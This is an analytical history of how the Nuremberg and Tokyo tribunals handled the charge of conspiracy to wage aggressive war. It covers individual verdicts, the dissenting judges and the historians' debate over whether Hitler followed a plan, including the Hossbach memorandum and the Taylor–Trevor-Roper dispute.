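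The judges still found that "continued planning, with aggressive war as the objective" was beyond doubt. They also endorsed a statement by Paul Schmidt, the German Foreign Office's interpreter, who said that the Nazi leaders had wanted to dominate Europe from the start, first by bringing all German speakers into the Reich and then by expanding for living space. Schmidt added that they seemed to improvise each step as new situations arose. The judges' position thus fell between the prosecutors' single plan and a purely opportunistic policy, and historians could still argue about how much the long-term aims explained.

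### Whether a dictator can have fellow conspirators

The defence had also raised the difficulty that troubled Biddle. Its lawyers argued that conspirators must take part knowingly and willingly. They said there is no conspiracy if one man imposes his will on the rest, and that "a conspiracy with a dictator at its head is a contradiction in itself".

On 19 July 1946, Jodl's lawyer, Franz Exner, told the International Military Tribunal that an officer who helps carry out a war plan shares it with his superior but has not chosen it or agreed to it. He is doing what his post demands. Jodl had taken up his wartime post because mobilisation orders assigned him to it. Exner said that if the war had started six weeks later, another general would have had the job and Jodl would have been commanding a mountain division. Jodl had reached Berlin on 23 August 1939, when the plan for the attack on Poland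 was ready, and first met Hitler on 3 September.

The judges answered that a plan carried out by several people is still a plan, even if only one of them conceived it. "Hitler could not make aggressive war by himself," they wrote. He needed statesmen, military leaders, diplomats and businessmen, and those who knew his aims and cooperated made themselves parties to his plan. The judges held that being assigned their tasks by a dictator did not excuse these men, just as serving a tyrannical boss does not excuse the members of a criminal gang.

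Biddle objected that nobody had deliberated with Hitler, and the judges answered by treating informed cooperation as enough. This answer is convincing on responsibility. A driver who takes orders from a frightening gang leader, and knows he is driving to a robbery, is still to blame even if he had no say in choosing the bank. The answer is less convincing on whether the men had made an agreement. Because the threshold for joining was so low, the case against each man depended on what he knew and how closely he had worked on the plans.

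Jodl failed on both points. The judges cited his work on the planned attack on Czechoslovakia and on the invasions of Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union. They did not claim that he had planned the attack on Poland, so Exner's account of August 1939, even if true, would not have cleared him.

### The eight convictions

The judges reached verdicts on 22 men, all of whom the indictment had accused of joining the conspiracy. They convicted eight of them on Count One, and the main reasons are below.

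| Defendant | Position | Link to the plans | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann Göring | Air force commander and head of the Four Year Plan | Led the military and diplomatic preparation for war | Death |
| Rudolf Hess | Hitler's deputy in the party | Hitler's closest confidant until 1941; helped arrange a secret mobilisation in 1938 | Life |
| Joachim von Ribbentrop | Foreign minister from 1938 | Negotiated over Poland in bad faith while knowing of the plans to attack | Death |
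| Wilhelm Keitel | Chief of the armed forces high command | Signed or initialled directives for a series of attacks | Death |
| Alfred Rosenberg | Head of the party's foreign affairs office | Promoted the attack on Norway; prepared the occupation of Soviet territory | Death |
| Erich Raeder | Commander of the navy | Attended the meeting of 5 November 1937; first conceived the invasion of Norway | Life |
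| Alfred Jodl | Chief of operations at the high command | Planned most of the campaigns from 1940 | Death |
| Konstantin von Neurath | Foreign minister until February 1938 | Attended the meeting of 5 November 1937 and afterwards continued to serve Hitler | 15 years |

The judges also convicted all eight on Count Two, for planning or waging particular wars. The conspiracy charge, which had caused so much argument in London and among the judges, therefore added nobody to those guilty of crimes against peace. The judges described the two counts as "in substance the same", since the prosecutors had offered the same evidence for both.

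The judges convicted four others on Count Two but not on Count One: Admiral Karl Dönitz, the interior minister Wilhelm Frick, the economics minister Walther Funk and Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the occupied Netherlands. The United Nations memorandum suggests that the judges saw the conspiracy as an agreement to use aggressive war as a general policy, and did not think that preparing for particular wars was enough to join it. Funk's case supports this reading, because he had helped prepare the economy for war with Poland and the Soviet Union. But the judges also said that he had not been a leading figure in originating the plans and that Count Two dealt adequately with his guilt, so they may have seen no need for a second conviction.

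Most of the other men acquitted on Count One had been too little involved in the decisions to go to war. Julius Streicher, who published a violently antisemitic newspaper, had attended none of the conferences at which Hitler explained his plans. Albert Speer took over arms production only in February 1942, after all the wars had begun.

The judges acquitted Ernst Kaltenbrunner and Franz von Papen of conspiracy because their part was limited to Austria. On the night of 11 March 1938, 500 SS men under Kaltenbrunner's command surrounded the Austrian chancellery. Papen, the German minister in Vienna, had spent years undermining the Austrian government. But the indictment did not charge the seizure of Austria as an aggressive war, and the judges treated it as an "aggressive act" on the way to later wars. They could convict either man of conspiracy only with evidence that he had joined in planning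 those wars or had planned to take Austria by war. The memorandum suggests that the distinction between an aggressive act and an aggressive war depended on whether the victim had fought back, which would mean that Austria's failure to resist helped the men who had plotted against it.

### Schacht and the test of knowledge

Hjalmar Schacht, the president of Germany's central bank, did as much as almost any civilian to make the wars possible. He raised large sums for weapons through five-year notes that the bank guaranteed, and as economics minister he organised industry for mobilisation. In May 1935 he told Hitler that rearmament should come before everything else. The judges called him a central figure in the rearmament programme and held his measures, especially the early ones, responsible for Germany's rapid rise as a military power.

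But rearmament was not a crime under the charter. The prosecutors had to prove that Schacht had carried it out as part of the plans for aggressive war, which meant proving that he knew of those plans. They had strong circumstantial evidence. His knowledge of German finance made him unusually well placed to see that Hitler's spending made sense only as preparation for war. He also stayed on after others might have left, and after the seizure of Austria he made a speech praising Hitler that ended with a triple "Sieg Heil".

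Schacht replied that he had wanted a strong Germany that other countries would treat as an equal, and that he had tried to slow rearmament once he saw its purpose. The record partly supported this. From 1936 he called for limits on arms spending, though on financial grounds, and the judges accepted that his policies would have left Germany unprepared for a general European war. He lost influence to Göring and resigned as economics minister in November 1937. In January 1939 he and the Reichsbank's other directors urged drastic cuts in arms spending, and Hitler dismissed him less than two weeks later. Hitler's inner circle was openly hostile to him.

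The judges acquitted Schacht because they concluded that the prosecutors had not proved his knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt. Nikitchenko dissented, disagreeing with the majority over how far a court could infer what a man knew from what someone in his position ought to have understood. The majority's caution is hard to reconcile with the prosecutors' original theory, under which Schacht's great services to the regime would themselves have been evidence that he had joined the conspiracy.

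The judges convicted Neurath, though they had acquitted Schacht. Schacht had contributed far more to German military power, but the judges had proof that Neurath knew it was meant for aggressive war, because he had heard Hitler speak on 5 November 1937. Neurath said that Hitler's words had shocked him so badly that he had a heart attack, and he soon offered to resign as foreign minister. But he then accepted other posts, took charge of the Foreign Office during the occupation of Austria, and told the Czechoslovak minister that Germany would honour its arbitration treaty with his country.

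The judges did not always require proof that a man had attended a meeting where Hitler explained his war plans. They decided that Rudolf Hess must have known of the plans because he was so close to Hitler. They would not infer the same knowledge from the posts held by Martin Bormann, who had worked under Hess before the war. They cleared Bormann of conspiracy but sentenced him to death in his absence for war crimes and crimes against humanity.

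## The Tokyo majority's plot since 1928 and the judges who disagreed

In November 1948, two years after the Nuremberg verdicts, the president of the Tokyo court, Sir William Webb of Australia, read out its judgment. It expressed the views of a majority of seven of the eleven judges, those from the United States, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, China, the Soviet Union and the Philippines. They adopted much of the Nuremberg judges' legal reasoning but went further on the facts, finding that one group of Japanese had pursued a single plan of conquest from the late 1920s until the surrender.

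After the verdicts, Webb told the courtroom that some of his colleagues disagreed. According to the record of the International Military Tribunal for the Far East, Radhabinod Pal of India dissented from the judgment, while Henri Bernard of France and Bert Röling of the Netherlands dissented from parts of it. Delfín Jaranilla of the Philippines supported the majority but wrote a separate opinion. Webb said he generally shared the majority's view of the facts and had written separately on the court's authority and the sentences. The defence lawyers asked for these opinions to be read in public, but the judges refused.

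Bernard explained in his *Dissenting Judgment of the Member from France* (1948) that he had not planned to write a dissent because he expected the majority to announce the decision in its own name. When it spoke for the whole tribunal instead, he wrote one so that no one would mistake his silence for agreement.

### What the majority cut from the charge

The 25 remaining defendants faced 756 charges of crimes against peace alone, because the prosecutors had accused most of them under most of the counts. The International Military Tribunal for the Far East began to reduce that number in its chapter on the law, and the judges eventually considered the individual defendants under only ten of the 55 counts.

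The Tokyo majority agreed with the Nuremberg judges that the charter made conspiracy a crime only for aggressive war, so they refused to consider conspiracy to murder or to break the laws of war. The prosecutors had defended two of the murder counts by arguing that killing in an unlawful war is murder, so anyone who conspires to wage such a war conspires to murder. The judges replied that the charter did not list conspiracy to murder as a crime.

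The majority held that anyone who later adopted the purpose of a conspiracy, and planned and prepared to achieve it, also became a conspirator. They saw no need to convict a conspirator of planning as well, and set aside the planning charges in Counts 6 to 17. They still decided who had waged each war, but gave no separate verdict on who had planned individual wars, such as the attack on the Dutch East Indies or the war in China, because the conspiracy finding covered all the planning.

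The judges also narrowed Count 1, which alleged a plan to dominate every country in or bordering the Pacific and Indian Oceans. Taken literally, that included much of the Americas. According to History Room's *IMTFE Findings*, a copy of the court's conclusions on the counts, the judges did not believe the conspirators had ever seriously resolved to go so far. They treated the grander statements as the hopes of individuals and limited the plan to East Asia, the western and south-western Pacific, the Indian Ocean and some of the islands there. They found too little evidence for Count 5, the alleged pact with Germany and Italy to dominate the world. Because they had upheld the reduced Count 1, they did not rule on Counts 2 to 4, which alleged narrower or more detailed versions of the plan.

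### From Ōkawa's programme to a plot

The majority traced the plan to Ōkawa Shūmei, a nationalist writer and an official of the South Manchurian Railway Company. In *The Military Domination of Japan and Preparations for War*, the International Military Tribunal for the Far East described a book he had published in 1924, in which he argued that Japan was the first state ever created and so had a divine mission to rule all nations. He called for the occupation of Siberia and the South Sea Islands. From 1925 he predicted a war between East and West in which Japan would champion the East. The Army General Staff often invited him to lecture.

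Tanaka Giichi became prime minister in April 1927. His cabinet hoped to extend Japan's influence in Manchuria by negotiation, but a group of officers, with Ōkawa and other civilians, argued for using force if necessary. The majority treated this group as the conspiracy. "The conspiracy was now in being," they wrote, and they held that it lasted until 1945. They did not identify a meeting at which its members had reached an agreement. They inferred the agreement because the officers and civilians advocated the same policy, and because later statements by other conspirators did not differ materially from Ōkawa's.

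In the majority's account, the conspirators then had to win control of Japan from politicians and officials who preferred to expand peacefully, or at least to choose more carefully when to fight. They used propaganda, military action in defiance of the cabinet, assassinations and attempted coups. In January 1931 Ōkawa and Lieutenant Colonel Hashimoto Kingorō began to plot an insurrection to install a military government. The General Staff supported them, but the plot failed when General Ugaki Kazushige, their choice for prime minister, refused to take part.

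The majority found that Ōkawa, Hashimoto and the Cherry Society, a group of officers around Hashimoto, then instigated the explosion near Mukden. In October 1931 Hashimoto and the society planned another coup, which also failed. The prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō, resigned in December, admitting that his cabinet could not control the army. His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, secretly opened talks with the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek about a gradual withdrawal from Manchuria, but had to abandon them when the military faction found out. Naval officers killed Inukai in May 1932, and the majority held that Hashimoto was a party to the plot.

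According to the majority, the conspirators carried out the attacks they needed one after another as they overcame their opponents at home. They conquered Manchuria and the neighbouring province of Jehol, then made war on the rest of China from 1937. They also prepared to seize the Soviet Union's eastern territories, but put this off because the war in China was taking so many troops and Germany had signed its pact with Moscow. Germany's victories in 1940 left the British, French and Dutch colonies weakly defended, and the conspirators took the opportunity to move south. The majority concluded that such far-reaching plans "were not the work of one man" but of many leaders acting on a common plan.

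Ōkawa never answered this account in court. On the day the trial opened, he slapped the head of Tōjō Hideki, the wartime prime minister, who was sitting in front of him. The judges later declared Ōkawa unfit to stand trial and suspended the case against him. That left them with his writings and no way to ask him what he had agreed with the officers of the General Staff, or when.

The Nuremberg judges had refused to treat *Mein Kampf* as a criminal plan. Ōkawa's 1924 book does not meet their standard either, and Ōkawa never sat in a cabinet. The Tokyo majority required a group to have adopted the book's policy before they would find a conspiracy, but they accepted officers' advocacy as proof that the officers had agreed to act.

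The majority's evidence was much stronger for 1931. The attempted coups were real conspiracies with identifiable members, and Hashimoto had confessed his part in the Mukden explosion. But this evidence does little to prove that the agreement already existed in 1928. By the majority's own account, the General Staff began to cooperate with Ōkawa after he launched a public campaign over Manchuria in April 1929. Hashimoto, whom the majority called a principal in forming the conspiracy, returned from Turkey in January 1930, six months after Tanaka's cabinet resigned.

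### Who belonged to it

The majority convicted 23 of the 25 defendants on Count 1. For many of them, the International Military Tribunal for the Far East's *Verdicts* give a date or period when they joined the conspiracy.

| Defendant | When he joined | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto Kingorō | Early | Plotted the coups of 1931 and the seizure of Manchuria |
| Koiso Kuniaki | 1931 | Helped lead the first attempted coup |
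| Itagaki Seishirō | By 1931 | Helped stage the Mukden explosion |
| Hirota Kōki | By 1933 | Supported expansion as foreign minister and later prime minister |
| Kido Kōichi | 1937 | Entered the cabinet and adopted the conspirators' views |
| Tōjō Hideki | 1937 | Became chief of staff of the Kwantung Army and planned for war |
| Mutō Akira | 1939 | Became head of the army ministry's Military Affairs Bureau |
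| Oka Takazumi | 1940 | Became head of the navy ministry's Naval Affairs Bureau |
| Satō Kenryō | 1941 | Reached a policy-making post, knowing Japan's aims in China |
| Shimada Shigetarō | October 1941 | Became navy minister and took part in the decisions for war |

The early members had plotted coups or helped to stage an incident. From the mid-1930s, the majority usually dated a man's membership from his appointment to a senior post, if he knew of the aggressive policy and furthered it. But once the conspirators supposedly controlled the state, a minister could hardly carry out the state's policy without also carrying out the conspirators'. The Nuremberg judges had tried to avoid this problem by refusing to treat a significant role in the party or government as evidence of conspiracy.

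The case against General Satō shows how much the conspiracy charge could depend on what a defendant knew. The judges found no evidence that he had plotted to influence policy before 1941, so they asked whether he knew by then that Japan's designs were criminal. They relied on a speech from August 1938 that detailed the terms Japan would demand from China and predicted a war with the Soviet Union. The speech is better evidence that he knew Japan was fighting a war of conquest in China than that he had joined an agreement about the whole region. His prediction of war with the Soviet Union does give the majority some support on the second point.

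A man could also be convicted of the conspiracy even if he had left office long before the attacks of 1941. Under the majority's rule, Count 1 covered anyone who had ever belonged to the conspiracy or had helped carry it out "with guilty knowledge". Hirota held no public office after 1938. The judges accepted that his advice in 1941 was consistent with opposing war against the Western powers and acquitted him of waging it, but they convicted him of a conspiracy whose aims included the territories Japan attacked that December.

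The majority did not apply this rule consistently. Shigemitsu Mamoru, the diplomat whom the Soviet prosecutor had proposed as a defendant, became foreign minister in 1943. The judges found that he then played a principal part in the Pacific war and knew it was aggressive. Their rule, as worded, should have made him guilty under Count 1. But they acquitted him of conspiracy because he had often advised against the conspirators' policies and nobody was developing those policies further by the time he took office.

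The other man they acquitted on Count 1 was General Matsui Iwane, who had commanded the troops at Nanjing. The judges thought his close association with the conspirators suggested he must have known their aims, but they would not convict him on that basis. They sentenced him to death for failing to stop the massacre there.

Count 1 made more difference in Tokyo than its counterpart had at Nuremberg, where every man convicted of conspiracy was also guilty under Count Two. The Tokyo judges convicted two diplomats, Ōshima Hiroshi and Shiratori Toshio, only of conspiracy and sentenced both to life imprisonment. Ōshima had worked in Berlin for a full military alliance with Germany, sometimes in defiance of his own foreign minister. Shiratori supported him as ambassador in Rome and wrote propaganda for expansion. The judges found that neither man had waged a war. By contrast, all seven men the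 court sentenced to death were convicted of war crimes.

### What could have counted against the plot

The majority's theory could explain both aggression and restraint. Under this theory, officers who defied the cabinet were using one of the plot's methods, a cabinet that resisted showed that the conspirators had not yet won, and a cabinet that gave way showed that they were winning. The judges treated the absence of a full-scale war with the Soviet Union as a postponement. These explanations may sometimes be right, since real conspirators do meet resistance and wait for better opportunities. But these events do little to confirm the theory, because it would have fit the opposite outcomes too.

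Army leaders decided to abandon the Mukden plot days before the explosion, although by the majority's account the General Staff had approved it. On 14 September 1931 the emperor warned the war minister, General Minami Jirō, that the army's plans in Manchuria must stop. The leaders made their decision at a meeting where Minami reported the warning, and he sent General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to Mukden with a letter ordering the Kwantung Army to abandon the plot too. Tatekawa did not deliver it until after the explosion on 18 September.

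In the majority's account, Tatekawa seems to have held the letter back intentionally, which suggests that a general in Tokyo helped the officers in Manchuria. But the meeting is hard to reconcile with the theory that the army command was already carrying out a national plan. If the army's leaders called off the attack and the Kwantung Army went ahead anyway, the officers in Manchuria may have been forcing a policy on their superiors.

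Minami's conduct was just as mixed. He had agreed to army budget cuts that September, and he later ordered the October coup abandoned. But he called the Mukden operation "righteous self-defence", did little to restrain the troops and defended their advances in cabinet. The judges convicted him on Count 1. They had good reason to hold him responsible for the conquest of Manchuria, but a weak or sympathetic minister could have behaved much the same way without belonging to a plot that began in 1928.

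The majority also listed the revolt of February 1936, in which young officers seized central Tokyo and killed several senior statesmen, among the conspirators' tactics. But the army command put the revolt down within days and had its leaders shot. Military influence over the government grew afterwards, so the conspirators could have gained from the revolt, but the officers who started it and the generals who crushed it were not carrying out the same plan in any ordinary sense.

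Some evidence did lead the majority to reduce the territory in Count 1, find Count 5 unproved and acquit two men of conspiracy. These decisions concerned how far the plot extended and who belonged to it. To test whether a single plot existed at all, the judges would have had to compare it with the most plausible alternative: a plot to take Manchuria in 1931, separate plots to overthrow cabinets, and later government decisions to fight China and the Western powers. The prosecutors had given them a way to do this by charging smaller conspiracies in Counts 2 to 4, but the judges upheld the largest charge first and left the smaller ones undecided.

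Evidence about how decisions were made could have helped the judges decide whether there had been a single plan or several separate ones. Separate plans would have seemed more likely if ministers in 1937 or 1941 had argued mainly about an immediate crisis, with no sign of following an earlier design. Proof that the planners of one attack had agreed on the next with their successors would have favoured a single plan. Similar statements about Japan's destiny could not prove a conspiracy, because people often share an ambition without agreeing to pursue it together, and a prosecutor has to show that they worked together.

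### The objections of law

The separate opinions questioned whether an agreement among Japanese leaders to wage all the wars would be a crime, and whether anyone had proved that they made one. A judge could accept either point and still dispute the other.

Webb doubted the legal basis for the conspiracy charge. In his *Separate Opinion of the President*, he treated the charter as binding but wrote that international law did not expressly include a crime of "naked conspiracy", meaning agreement alone. He thought that judges who borrowed it from English or American law would be making new law. He had drafted a judgment of more than 600 pages, hoping his colleagues would adopt it, but withdrew it and filed only a short opinion.

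Webb recorded no dissent, and his doubt would not have affected most of the verdicts, because the majority had also convicted 21 of the 23 conspirators of waging aggressive war. The other two were Ōshima and Shiratori. If agreement alone was not a crime, the judges would have had to acquit them or return to the planning charges they had set aside.

Pal's legal objection was much broader. Nakajima Takeshi explains it in *The Tokyo Tribunal, Justice Pal and the Revisionist Distortion of History* (2011), a study of the dissent and its later misuse by Japanese nationalists. Pal accepted that the victors could set up a court and try people for breaches of the existing laws of war, but he denied that they could create new crimes. In his view, the charter could only determine which acts came before the judges, who then had to decide whether those acts had been crimes under international law at the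 time. He concluded that neither aggressive war nor conspiracy to wage it had been an international crime.

The encyclopedia article *Tokyo Trial* notes that the common-law countries had a built-in majority on the court. Yet two judges from those countries, Webb and Pal, did not accept conspiracy as a separate crime. Bernard, who came from a Continental system, disagreed with the majority for quite different reasons.

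Bernard agreed with Pal that the judges could examine whether the charter's rules were valid. Unlike Pal, he thought aggressive war had always been a crime under natural law, the basic principles that he believed reason and conscience made binding on everyone. He also objected that the majority gave conspiracy priority over planning and preparing a war, which he considered more serious than merely agreeing to one. He thought the judges should have decided the planning charges and convicted on them where the evidence allowed.

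Bernard also thought the majority was wrong to exclude conspiracy to commit war crimes. He imagined a Japanese scientist who agrees with a general to use a discovery that can wipe out the population of a region. If soldiers then used it on the general's orders, he argued, the scientist would not be responsible for the deaths under the majority's reading of the charter. Bernard saw no reason why the Allies would have wanted to punish an agreement to start a war but not an agreement to destroy a population. His example makes a strong case for holding the scientist liable once the killing has taken place, but a weaker one for making the agreement a crime if nobody carries it out.

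Röling took a middle position on aggressive war. He did not think it had been a crime in the ordinary sense before 1939, but he believed the victors could imprison those responsible if they remained dangerous, much as a state may detain political offenders. He would not have sentenced anyone to death for crimes against peace alone. He could thus support the charter's result without accepting that starting a war was morally or legally the same as murder.

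### The objections of fact

Bernard also doubted that the prosecutors had proved the plot, complaining that they had offered no direct evidence of who had formed it, when or where. Courts often have to infer a conspiracy from what people did, since few conspirators record their agreements, and many Japanese records were missing. His complaint is much stronger against the agreement of 1928, for which the majority had to rely on public advocacy and later events, than against the plots of 1931, for which there was testimony and a confession.

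Bernard's objections to the procedure made him trust the majority's inference less. In a French criminal case of this seriousness, an investigating magistrate would have gathered evidence for both sides before the trial, but no one did this for the Tokyo defendants. Bernard also complained that the eleven judges never met together to discuss the draft findings of fact. He thought it unjust to try these men when the emperor, whom he regarded as a principal author of the war, had escaped prosecution. The majority may still have read the events correctly, but a theory covering seventeen years of another country's politics needed critical discussion by the full court, and by Bernard's account that never happened.

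Pal examined the alleged plot event by event in the longest part of his dissent. He called the killing of Zhang Zuolin a "dastardly act of murder", Nakajima notes, but found nothing to connect it with a wider plan. He was willing to accept that young officers of the Kwantung Army had staged the explosion at Mukden, but saw no substantial evidence linking any of the defendants to them. Although he described the creation of Manchukuo as a farce and the army's advance in defiance of the cabinet as reprehensible, he thought bad policies could be explained without "a theory of conspiracy".

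Pal argued that Japan had imitated the Western empires, and wrote of its statesmen and diplomats that "they did not conspire." The Western powers had forced Japan to sign unequal treaties in the nineteenth century, and its leaders learned that other countries respected military strength. They then sought colonies by methods that Britain and France had used, and came to believe that Japan could not survive without Manchuria. Pal thought the decision to fight the United States resulted from the failed negotiations of 1941, when American demands left Japan cornered.

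Pal was right to ask for evidence connecting one event with the next, and asking for it reveals the gap between the murder of 1928 and the later wars. He was less convincing on Mukden. The majority named the defendants Itagaki and Doihara Kenji, both on the staff of the Kwantung Army, among the planners, and historians have since confirmed Itagaki's central role. Pal also compared Japan with the Western empires, but officers can conspire to make conquests even if they are copying other countries, so the comparison does not bear directly on the conspiracy charge.

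Pal went too far in the other direction on 1941. Japan's leaders could have given up much of what they had taken in China, and they chose to fight partly to keep it. Improvised aggression describes that choice better than either a plot dating from 1928 or a war that circumstances forced on Japan. Scholars have since replaced the court's conspiracy theory with more detailed accounts, as the textbook chapter *Rise of Ultranationalism and the Pacific War* notes, but most do not share Pal's view that American diplomacy was mainly to blame.

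Röling's disagreement on the facts was narrower. He would have acquitted five men of all charges: Hirota, Kido, Shigemitsu, Field Marshal Hata Shunroku and Tōgō Shigenori, foreign minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. He would have let most of the other convictions for crimes against peace stand. He thought the majority had failed to distinguish people who wanted war from people who had served beside them while trying to avoid or end it.

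Tōgō said that he had joined Tōjō's cabinet in October 1941 on the assurance that it would make every effort to reach a settlement with the United States. He had won some concessions from the army, but stayed in office when the talks failed, because he thought it would be cowardly to resign. The majority rejected this defence, pointing out that he did resign in September 1942, over the treatment of occupied countries, so he could have resigned over the war. That is a fair criticism of his decision to stay, but it does not show that he shared the aims of the men he had been arguing with when he took office. Röling thought that a man who joined a government to prevent a war should not become guilty because he failed.

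Hirota's case depended on the policy statement his cabinet adopted in August 1936. The majority treated it as a step towards the war of 1941. Röling gave more weight to its wording, which called for a gradual and peaceful advance into the southern seas. The majority knew that Hirota preferred diplomacy, but held that he had always agreed to force when diplomacy failed to get what Japan wanted. His support for the war in China is evidence for this finding. It is less clear that in 1936 he had already agreed to fight the Western powers, as the conspiracy in Count 1 required.

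## Whether Hitler's wars followed a plan

The Tokyo judges had to infer a plan from events, but historians of Germany have a record of Hitler telling his commanders, almost two years before the war, which countries he meant to seize first. An American prosecutor read it out at Nuremberg on 26 November 1945. In PHDN's transcript, he called it one of the most striking documents the Allies had captured and the men at the meeting "an influential group of Nazi conspirators". The Nuremberg judges used the meeting to date the earliest plans they could prove. Historians have since disagreed about almost everything to do with the meeting except roughly what Hitler said.

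### The meeting of 5 November 1937

The heads of the armed services had wanted the meeting in order to discuss steel. Germany was trying to supply its consumers, export enough to pay for imports, put up the party's prestige buildings and rearm at the same time. Wright and Stafford explain in *A Blueprint for World War?* that rearmament was falling well behind its targets, and the service chiefs expected Hitler to decide who should get less steel. The war minister, Field Marshal Werner von Blomberg, summoned Göring, Raeder and General Werner von Fritsch, who commanded the army. Hossbach and the foreign minister, Neurath, also attended. Neurath had no part in the quarrel over steel, so Hitler had probably decided beforehand to talk about foreign policy.

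Hossbach wrote his account five days later, largely from memory. Hitler said he was too busy to read it and never approved the text. In 1943 a staff officer, Count Kirchbach, found the manuscript in the army's files and made a copy, which reached the Allies after the war. The prosecutors worked from a photograph of a copy. The manuscript and Kirchbach's copy have both since disappeared, which has encouraged claims of forgery.

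The evidence is against those claims. Göring, Raeder and Neurath had all attended the meeting. At Nuremberg they disputed what Hitler had meant but did not deny that he had said it. Nuremberg.media's *Key Evidence Against Hitler* (2020) reports that all the defendants accepted the record as a whole as authentic. Hossbach could not vouch for every word of the photographed text, but he recognised the contents and style as his own.

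General Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, saw the record in November 1937, and his notes on it provide an independent check on the Nuremberg text. The British historian Tim Mason compared the two and found that they matched. Koch (1968), in *Hitler and the Origins of the Second World War*, agreed with one reservation. Beck did not mention Hitler's proposal to drive millions of people out of Austria and Czechoslovakia, and Koch thought a man of Beck's character would have objected to it. But Beck was mainly attacking Hitler's strategy, so his silence about the proposal is weak evidence that somebody added it later.

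### The three cases and what followed

*Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937) records that Hitler asked his listeners to treat what he was about to tell them as his last will and testament if he died. He argued that Germany could not grow enough food for its people and could not safely depend on imports, because Britain controlled the sea routes. Germany therefore needed farmland in Europe, he said, and could take it only by force. He expected Britain and France, which he called two "hate-inspired antagonists", to oppose any further growth in German power.

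Hitler then considered when to act. He put the latest possible date at 1943 to 1945, which he called Case 1. By then Germany's new weapons would be ageing, other countries would have caught up, and a shortage of foreign currency could turn a bad harvest into a food crisis. He would act sooner if unrest inside France tied down the French army (Case 2) or if France was at war with another country (Case 3). That country was most likely to be Italy, whose intervention in the Spanish Civil War was causing tension in the Mediterranean. He was resolved to use such a war whenever it came, "even as early as 1938". If Germany went to war, its first objective would be to overthrow Austria and Czechoslovakia together.

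None of the others objected on moral grounds. Blomberg and Fritsch warned that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies, and that France could fight Italy and still outnumber the Germans in the west. Blomberg added that the Czechs had built fortifications as strong as France's Maginot Line. Neurath doubted that a Mediterranean war was close, and Hitler said it could come in the summer of 1938. But when Fritsch offered to give up a holiday due to begin on 10 November, Hitler told him that war was not that close.

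Most of Hitler's forecasts were wrong, as the table below shows, but he was right about Britain and France's attitude to the Czechs.

| What Hitler expected in November 1937 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Germany would solve its "problem of space" by 1943–45 at the latest | It went to war in September 1939 with its largest arms programmes unfinished |
| Unrest might paralyse the French army | France had no government when German troops entered Austria, but its army was free to fight |
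| Italy might be at war with France and Britain by summer 1938 | Italy signed an agreement with Britain in April 1938 |
| The Spanish Civil War could last another three years | Franco won it in spring 1939 |
| Germany would attack Austria and Czechoslovakia together | It took Austria in March 1938 and Czechoslovakia in two stages, without a war |
| Britain, and probably France, had written off the Czechs | Both agreed at Munich to give Germany the Sudetenland |
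| Poland would be unlikely to fight a victorious Germany | Poland took some Czech territory after Munich, and Germany attacked Poland in 1939 |
| Soviet intervention was very doubtful | The Soviet Union stayed out in 1938 and made a pact with Germany in 1939 |

Cases 2 and 3 never occurred, yet Hitler had taken both countries within seventeen months, so the cases were not a timetable. He seems to have chosen the two targets first and then looked for circumstances in which he could take them easily. When different circumstances arose, he used those.

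The date in Case 1 is harder to dismiss. Koch cites the record of a conversation in October 1938 in which Ribbentrop, by then foreign minister, told his Italian counterpart that war with the Western democracies was possible in four or five years. Germany's leaders therefore still had roughly the same years in mind twelve months after the meeting, which suggests that they did expect a major war and that the war of 1939 came earlier than they expected.

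Hossbach's record is a poor guide to the later wars. It contains no plan to attack Poland, and Hitler discussed the Soviet Union only as a country that might interfere. According to PHDN, he received the Polish ambassador on the day of the meeting, and a communiqué confirmed that Danzig need not cause difficulties between Germany and Poland. Nothing he told his commanders that afternoon contradicted this assurance, although it looks like a trick with hindsight.

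### Taylor's opportunist

In 1961 the Oxford historian A. J. P. Taylor denied that Hitler had planned the war. In foreign policy, he argued, Hitler was a traditional German statesman who wanted to free his country from the Treaty of Versailles and make it the greatest power in Europe. Hitler waited for others to create opportunities and then took them. In Taylor's account, Schuschnigg brought on the Austrian crisis by calling his plebiscite, and the Sudeten Nazis built up the tension over Czechoslovakia without guidance from Berlin. Taylor saw the occupation of Prague as an unforeseen result of events in Slovakia, and the war over Poland as a mistake caused by diplomatic blunders on both sides.

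Taylor read the November meeting as a manoeuvre in domestic politics. In his view, Hitler wanted more money for arms, which Schacht was resisting on financial grounds, so Hitler talked to the conservative generals about danger and opportunity to separate them from Schacht. Taylor took the years 1943 to 1945 to mean "this year, next year, sometime". This reading has some support, since Göring told the Nuremberg court that the meeting was meant to make Fritsch speed up the army's rearmament, and it had begun with a dispute over steel. But Schacht was already on his way out of the economics ministry, so Hitler had little need for a four-hour meeting and a political testament to isolate him.

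Hugh Trevor-Roper, another Oxford historian, attacked the book within months. Robertson (1971) reprinted his review in a collection also called *The Origins of the Second World War*. Trevor-Roper complained mainly that Taylor had ignored what Hitler repeatedly announced and then did. In *Mein Kampf* Hitler had called for an empire of settlement in the East, and in 1941 he invaded the Soviet Union to get one. Germany also had to be strong enough to defeat the West, because Britain and France might fight to stop its armies on the way. Trevor-Roper treated Austria and Czechoslovakia as steps towards that larger conquest.

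Trevor-Roper also quoted passages that Taylor had left out. Taylor believed that Hitler wanted only Danzig from Poland and had blundered into war over it, but on 23 May 1939 Hitler told his commanders that Danzig was "not the subject of the dispute at all" and that he meant to expand Germany's living space in the East. Taylor dismissed such speeches as talk for effect. Trevor-Roper asked why Hitler should have misled the officers who would have to fight the war, when he needed them to be ready for it.

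Taylor replied with a mock lesson, "How to Quote", which set Trevor-Roper's summaries beside Taylor's original sentences to show that Trevor-Roper had made him sound more indulgent towards Hitler than he was. Some of these complaints were fair, but they did not refute the evidence that Hitler had helped create most of the opportunities he used.

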